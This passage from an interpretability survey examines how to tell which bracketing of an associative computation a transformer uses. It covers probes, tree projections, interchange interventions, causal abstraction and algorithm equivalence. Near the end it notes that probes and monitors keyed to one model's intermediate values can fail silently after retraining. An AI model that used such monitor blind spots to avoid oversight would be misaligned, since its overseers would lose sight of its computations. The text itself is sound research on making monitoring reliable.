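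Wu and colleagues also check each written step without a reference proof. A language model translates the step into formal logic, and a theorem prover tests whether it follows from the statements it cites. The resulting verdicts agreed with human experts on 95% of proofs, compared with 84% for the best language model judging with a reference. But the method works only if the model writes its steps down. Activations contain no explicit list of claims and premises, so researchers who study them still have to propose which values to look for.

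A proof that is certain to be valid doesn't help either if the evaluator treats its steps as compulsory. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) makes this point about datasets whose creators build a problem around a known proof. The proof's steps may be unnecessary even though it is valid, because the same premises may allow a shorter proof.

### Accepting any valid grouping

For an associative operation, a set of intermediate values is valid when each value covers a contiguous segment and any two segments are either nested or separate. A tree may contain ab and abcd, or ab and cd, but not ab and bc. For a sequence of n elements, any n − 1 different segments form a complete grouping if they satisfy this rule, each has at least two elements, and one of them is the whole sequence.

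An evaluator could train a probe for every segment and accept the model if the segments the probes can read include a complete grouping. Eight elements have 28 segments of two or more elements, and 64 have 2,016, so the number of probes grows quickly but remains manageable. For a scan, the evaluator would have to apply the rule to each output separately, because segments from the trees of different positions can overlap, as a₁a₂ and a₂a₃ do after the first layer.

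The rule still excludes some correct methods. A network may combine three blocks at once, or compute parity by adding up elements that aren't neighbours. Failing the test would only show that the model doesn't use a binary grouping of contiguous blocks.

It is also much easier to match one of many trees by chance than one particular tree. With four elements, there are five segments besides the single elements and the whole: ab, bc, cd, abc and bcd. Each of the five possible groupings contains two of them. Suppose the probes are useless, and each independently has a 1/2 chance of giving the right value. A particular grouping then has a 1/4 chance of matching, but the chance that at least one of the five matches is 21/32, or about 66%. With eight elements, there are 429 groupings, each containing six segments besides the single elements and the whole, so the expected number of complete matches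 is 429/64, or nearly seven trees per input.

An evaluator who scores a trained model by the best-fitting of 429 trees should therefore score the random-network baseline the same way, rather than by one fixed tree.

Choosing the tree on one set of inputs and testing it on held-out inputs helps even more. In the four-element example, useless probes match on ten inputs in a row about 1.5% of the time if we may choose a new tree for each input, but less than once in 200,000 times if one tree has to match all ten. This assumes that the model brackets all inputs of the same length in the same way. If it doesn't, the evaluator would need a rule that predicts the grouping from the input, and would have to test that rule on new inputs.

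### Searching for the best tree

In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed a way to find a tree without specifying in advance which values its nodes should hold. They designed it for sentences, where linguists often disagree about the correct tree. They point out that a comparison with one theory's trees will miss a model organised according to another.

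When a computation works upwards through a tree, the result for a block depends only on what is inside the block. Their method therefore computes a representation of each block twice, once in the full sentence and once with attention to the rest of the sentence switched off above a chosen layer. If the two are nearly the same, the block is a good candidate for a node. A parsing algorithm then searches for the tree with the smallest total difference across its blocks. The final score is the gap between this total and the average for random trees. Without that correction, a network that ignored context would fit every tree well and look highly structured.

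Murty and colleagues applied this to transformers with encoders of two to six layers, trained on three tasks that turn sentences or nested commands into formal outputs. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training. On two of the tasks, the trees also moved closer to the reference syntax. The search itself doesn't use that syntax, but the researchers did use the reference trees to choose the layer above which to switch off outside attention. To check the recovered trees, they changed one word and measured the effect on another word at a fixed distance. In six of the eight encoders, the effect was larger when both words were in the same block of the recovered tree. With random trees, sharing a block made little difference.

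These encoders let every position attend to the whole input. The method would fail on causal transformers, which most of the experiments on permutations use. In a causal model, a block that starts at the first element has nothing before it and can't attend to anything after it, so switching off outside attention changes nothing. The difference is therefore exactly zero for every prefix. The sequential tree consists entirely of prefixes and single elements, and the single elements are the same in all trees. An exact search would always return the sequential tree, whatever the model computes, so the method would unintentionally become a left-to-right reference.

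Even when the method works, the recovered tree describes only how the final representations behave. Murty and colleagues say it needn't match the routes information takes through the attention heads. The tree could show that a network behaves as though it merged blocks, but not when or where the merging happens.

### Adding timing and patching

The layer at which each value appears gives some of the information that a list of values leaves out. This is why the layer-by-layer signatures of Li and colleagues can separate a scan from a chain, even though both contain every state. But eight elements have 68 groupings that are only one step deeper than the balanced one. If a layer sometimes does less than a full round of merging, or a value becomes readable one layer late, the evaluator can't tell the balanced tree from dozens of others by depth alone. A different timing profile also isn't a sign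 of an error, since a correct network can spread each round over several layers.

Patching in a different segment product is a more specific test, because a purely sequential model has no such value to replace. This interchange intervention can provide evidence for a particular merge without comparing the whole network with a reference tree. However, each merge needs its own experiment, and the researcher has to know where the model stores the value. If the model has a second copy elsewhere, replacing only one may leave the output unchanged even though the proposed grouping is right.

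## Are two groupings still equivalent when their intermediate values can be read or changed?

Two groupings can agree on every answer and still differ for anyone who looks inside. Adding three numbers is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose we run (x + y) + z on a base input (2, 3, 4) and a source input (5, 1, 6). If we replace the value of x + y in the base run with its value from the source run, it changes from 5 to 6, and the answer changes from 9 to 10. If the procedure is x + (y + z), we can replace y + z instead. Its value is 7 in both runs, so the answer stays 9. Since addition is commutative, a procedure could also start with x + z.

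| Procedure | Intermediate sum, base | Intermediate sum, source | Answer for the base | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y) + z | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| x + (y + z) | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| (x + z) + y | 6 | 11 | 9 | 14 |

The swap in the second row leaves the output at 9 because y + z is 7 in both inputs. In a real experiment, this result would look the same as a swap that failed to take effect. The source (5, 1, 8) would be better, since the three swaps then give 10, 11 and 16.

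We could call two procedures equivalent if they give the same output on every input. Stricter definitions could also require them to contain the same readable intermediate values, or to respond in the same way when we change those values. Associativity guarantees only that the outputs are the same.

Two procedures can also have the same readable values but respond differently when one is changed. On eight elements, both the chain and the scan compute every prefix product. If we change a₀a₁a₂a₃ in the chain, all four later states change. In the scan, only the last of these four uses that product, so the other three stay the same.

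### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of swap to test explanations of neural networks, and its introductory example is also a sum of three numbers. The paper describes a proposed procedure as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if we can match each variable to a part of the network so that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

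For the sum, researchers hypothesize that the network stores x + y in one place and z in another, then adds the two. They first search for these places, then patch the activations at a proposed place from a source run into a base run and compare the output with what the hypothesized procedure predicts. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping x + y should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the predictions hold for every pair of inputs, and for z as well as x + y, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. Three digits from 0 to 9 make 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger tasks, researchers have to test a sample. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

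This pair of inputs can't distinguish the groupings, because swapping y + z also gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. This happens whenever x and z differ by the same amount between the two inputs. It is true of 6.7% of pairs of inputs made of random digits, so a large sample will distinguish the groupings but a single example may not.

A probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the answer, but an interchange intervention on them fails. The activations that hold x + y may also contain some information about z, which the hypothesis allows as long as swapping those activations doesn't change the z that the network adds.

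### GPT-2 adds three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ran this experiment on a transformer in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and it learned to do so perfectly. They then tested seven hypotheses about each layer. Three were that the layer holds X, Y or Z as a separate value, three were that it holds X+Y, Y+Z or X+Z, and the last was that it holds the full sum.

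A network may spread a value over many neurons, so the researchers looked for directions in the activations instead of individual neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation so that the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. A prompt such as "4+2+8=" has six tokens with 768 numbers each, or 4,608 in total. The researchers swapped 64, 128 or 256 coordinates and got similar results.

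Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately, which suggests that the network hadn't yet added them. At layer 11, they could find only the full sum. The change between these layers was gradual, and X+Y was more accurate there than Y+Z or X+Z. X+Y and Z, the two values added in the last step of (X+Y)+Z, did better than every other hypothesis except the full sum. Pîslar and colleagues think causal attention probably explains why X+Y did better than the other pairs, since the position of Y can attend to X but not to Z.

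However, X+Y was only partly accurate in these layers, so the sequential grouping doesn't fully describe what the network does. We also can't tell from this result whether transformers tend to use balanced groupings, because every grouping of three numbers has the same depth.

### A hypothesis that always passes

The full sum scored perfectly at every layer, even in the first layers, where the network still held the three numbers separately. If we copy all three numbers from the source, the network then adds them and outputs the source's answer, as the hypothesis predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call the full-sum hypothesis the trivial model because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. So high accuracy doesn't show that a network has already computed a value.

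The X+Y hypothesis has a milder form of this problem. If a layer stores X and Y separately, copying both from the source gives the same answer as copying their sum. The same is true of the other two pairs, so a layer that hasn't added anything can pass the tests for all three groupings. Better evidence for addition is that X+Y remains accurate where X and Y separately do not. The middle layers partly show this pattern, but it could also arise if the network still held both numbers in a form that a rotation can't separate.

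Accuracy therefore favours weaker hypotheses. To correct for this, Pîslar and colleagues also measure a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs it explains without falling back on the trivial model. They then combine hypotheses by using different ones for different inputs. They give the example of a network that computes X+Y first when X is small, computes Y+Z first when X is medium-sized, and adds all three at once when X is large.

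They looked for the real assignments by swapping activations between all pairs of the 1,000 inputs and searching for large sets of inputs on which each hypothesis reached a required accuracy. At layer 7, combinations of hypotheses explained more inputs than single hypotheses when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, all the single hypotheses and combinations did about equally well, so a researcher who tolerates 20% failures may be unable to choose between groupings.

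Several of the successful combinations joined a separate number with a partial sum, such as X with X+Y. This suggests that by layer 7 the network may be further along with some inputs than with others, which need not mean that it brackets them differently.

In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated logical formulas such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y), meaning "not (not X and Y)". One can work out the brackets first and negate the result, or use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the formula as X ∨ ¬Y, "X or not Y". As with regrouping, both methods give the same answer but produce different intermediate values. At layer 10, one combination explained 88% of the 64 inputs without a failed swap, while each of its parts explained less than half.

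The search method partly guarantees these gains. It begins with the hypothesis that explains the most inputs and then adds others, so a combination explains at least as many inputs as its best member. It also uses the same swaps to assign the inputs and to score the result, so the assignments still need to be tested on new inputs.

### How much translation is allowed?

Rotating the activations before swapping them is a kind of translation, and the more translations we allow, the more procedures a network will match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example that amounts to a change of grouping. It uses XNOR, an associative operation that gives 1 if two bits are equal and 0 otherwise.

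Their first circuit uses the balanced grouping. It applies XNOR to the first two bits and to the last two, then to the two results. Their second circuit stores two prefix products, one for the first two bits and one for all four, and outputs the second. We can recover the value for the last two bits from these, because it is 1 exactly when the two stored values are equal. Each state of one circuit therefore corresponds to a single state of the other.

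If every one-to-one translation is allowed, the second circuit implements the balanced grouping, but interventions become awkward. To set the first pair's value to 1 and leave the last pair alone, we have to fix one of the second circuit's stored values at 1 and also replace the rule for the other so that it depends only on the last two bits. (The paper describes this as setting the value to 0, but the replacement it gives sets it to 1.) Changing only the stored value for the first pair doesn't affect the output, because the output doesn't use that value.

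Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that whether a system implements a procedure depends on which translations we accept, and that we should choose these based on the explanation's purpose. Many researchers accept only linear translations, such as rotations. This restriction rules out the translation between the two XNOR circuits, since no weighted sum of two bits can separate the cases where they are equal from those where they differ. It may not rule out the translation between groupings of ordinary addition, because the sum of the last two numbers is the total minus the sum of the first two, and subtraction is linear.

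If the translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate values is unrestricted, passing the test no longer shows which grouping the network uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. One is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. A complicated translation can then work out the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself, even if the network never does. Another is that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, so a 99-step chain still couldn't match a 12-layer network, but any grouping shallow enough to fit could.

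A network that kept only the sum of x and y would violate the first assumption, since 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 would produce the same activations. But a transformer adds to its residual stream and doesn't automatically erase what was there. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

They also found such translations in practice. On the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence, non-linear translations reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, linear translations became less accurate at the third layer, while non-linear ones worked almost perfectly at every layer. Researchers use such differences between layers to infer the order of a computation, and they would lose them with non-linear translations.

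These results give some support for restricting the translations. As training progressed, simpler translations became good enough, and linear ones came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained language model. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for higher accuracy.

### When several explanations pass

Even a simple translation between an algorithm's variables and a network's neurons can leave more than one explanation of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ. They tested two algorithms built from different logic gates, and both matched the network perfectly. The two algorithms had a combined 159 perfect assignments of variables to neurons.

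In further experiments, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid assignment. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny, so we can infer little from the counts about how many explanations a large model would have. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

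They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to let us predict and control what the network does. They cite a debate about distributed alignment search. Critics argued that its swaps may activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let us predict and control the network's behaviour. This is a good answer for editing the network, but it doesn't help us find out which grouping the network uses when nobody intervenes.

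Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The groupings X+Y and Y+Z, by contrast, usually predict different answers once we fix where we intervene and which translation we use. The ambiguity arises because we can choose a new place or translation for each hypothesis.

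### One procedure or several?

One could argue that all groupings of an associative operation are the same procedure, because they give the same result for every input. Mathematicians write abcd without brackets for this reason. On this view, an evaluator who marks a regrouped computation as wrong has mistaken an implementation detail for part of the method.

The argument against equivalence is that monitors, edits and errors all act on intermediate values. Suppose an account that starts at zero receives 100, pays out 80 and receives 40. Its balance is 100, then 20, then 60. If we combine the last two transactions first, we get −40, and a monitor that flags negative balances would raise a false alarm. If the first deposit were 50, the balance really would fall to −30, but the regrouped computation would still contain −40, so the monitor couldn't distinguish the two cases from that value.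 Groupings also differ in what they must track, such as the "uncertain" carry in addition and the partial states that only a left-to-right computation can update.

In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no precise definition can settle in general whether two programs express the same algorithm. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a definition that distinguishes programs expressing the same algorithm from programs that merely compute the same function.

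Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder. For 8 and 5, the usual version goes through the pairs (8, 5), (5, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1). A variant replaces the larger number with its distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller one, so it goes from (8, 5) to (5, 2) to (2, 1). The two runs share only their first and last pairs, yet people call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, so different intermediate values don't seem to make a different algorithm here.

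Sorting suggests the opposite. Merging two sorted lists is associative, so we can sort a pile of exam papers by merging them in any grouping. The sequential grouping, called insertion sort, adds one paper at a time to a sorted pile. The balanced grouping, called mergesort, merges piles of equal size. Programmers rightly treat these as two algorithms, because sorting 1,024 papers in random order takes about 260,000 comparisons on average with insertion sort and fewer than 10,000 with mergesort.

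Blass and colleagues use these two methods to show why "the same algorithm" is hard to define. One can split the papers into small piles, sort each by insertion, and then merge the piles. With one paper per pile, this is mergesort, and with all the papers in a single pile, it is insertion sort. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough of these small changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. If "the same algorithm" were an equivalence relation, mergesort and insertion sort would have to be the same algorithm.

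Groupings also form a series from balanced to sequential. If we combine 1,024 elements in chains within blocks and then merge the blocks in pairs, the depth is 10 for blocks of two, 11 for blocks of four, 14 for blocks of eight and 1,023 for one block of 1,024. A transformer could use any of these groupings that fits within its layers, so there may be no clear answer to whether it is sequential or balanced.

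Blass and colleagues conclude that a useful standard for when two algorithms are the same has to depend on the purpose. Someone who runs a program may care about its speed or memory use, while someone who uses it in a proof may care only about the underlying idea. Other researchers have proposed more precise standards. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023), for example, defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so programs with different code can express the same algorithm. But if the traces record intermediate products, different groupings will usually count as different algorithms.

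### Rounding can change the answer

The argument that different groupings are the same procedure also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round the results of addition, so it isn't quite associative, and the outputs of two groupings can differ as well as their intermediate values. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

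The difference is usually tiny, but it can be large when big numbers cancel. In the same format, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because the computer rounds −10¹⁶ + 1 back to −10¹⁶.

Depth also affects how much error can build up. When we add positive numbers, no number passes through more additions than the depth of the grouping, and each addition can introduce a small relative error. On long inputs, the sequential grouping can therefore build up far more error than the balanced one.

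Permutations and parities are less sensitive to rounding errors because they have a limited number of possible values. If a layer turns a slightly wrong activation back into the nearest valid state, the error disappears. Rounding matters more when a network adds up a continuous quantity, as it would if it computed carries from a weighted sum.

### Which standard does a purpose need?

Whether two groupings are equivalent depends on what we can observe. If we only want correct answers, as in a benchmark that scores final answers, equal outputs are enough, as long as rounding errors are small enough to ignore. Someone judging whether a model's reasoning is valid needs more than the right answer, but should accept every valid grouping.

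For transformers, we also have to say which inputs we mean. A chain and a scan with the same number of layers may give the same outputs on every short input but different outputs on inputs that need more layers than the chain has, so accuracy on short inputs doesn't establish equal outputs on longer ones.

Monitoring also depends on which intermediate values can be read. A probe trained to find x + y is of little use on a network that computes y + z, even if both networks always give the right answer. This could be a practical problem when developers retrain a model. Li and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data could lead a model to a different algorithm, so a monitor that worked on the old model may fail on the new one without any drop in the model's accuracy that would alert users.

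Two groupings are equivalent for editing only if changing an intermediate value has the same effect in both. Correcting a state halfway through a computation requires knowing which later values depend on it. In a chain, the correction carries through to everything computed from that state, but in a scan the same edit may leave most of the later states wrong.
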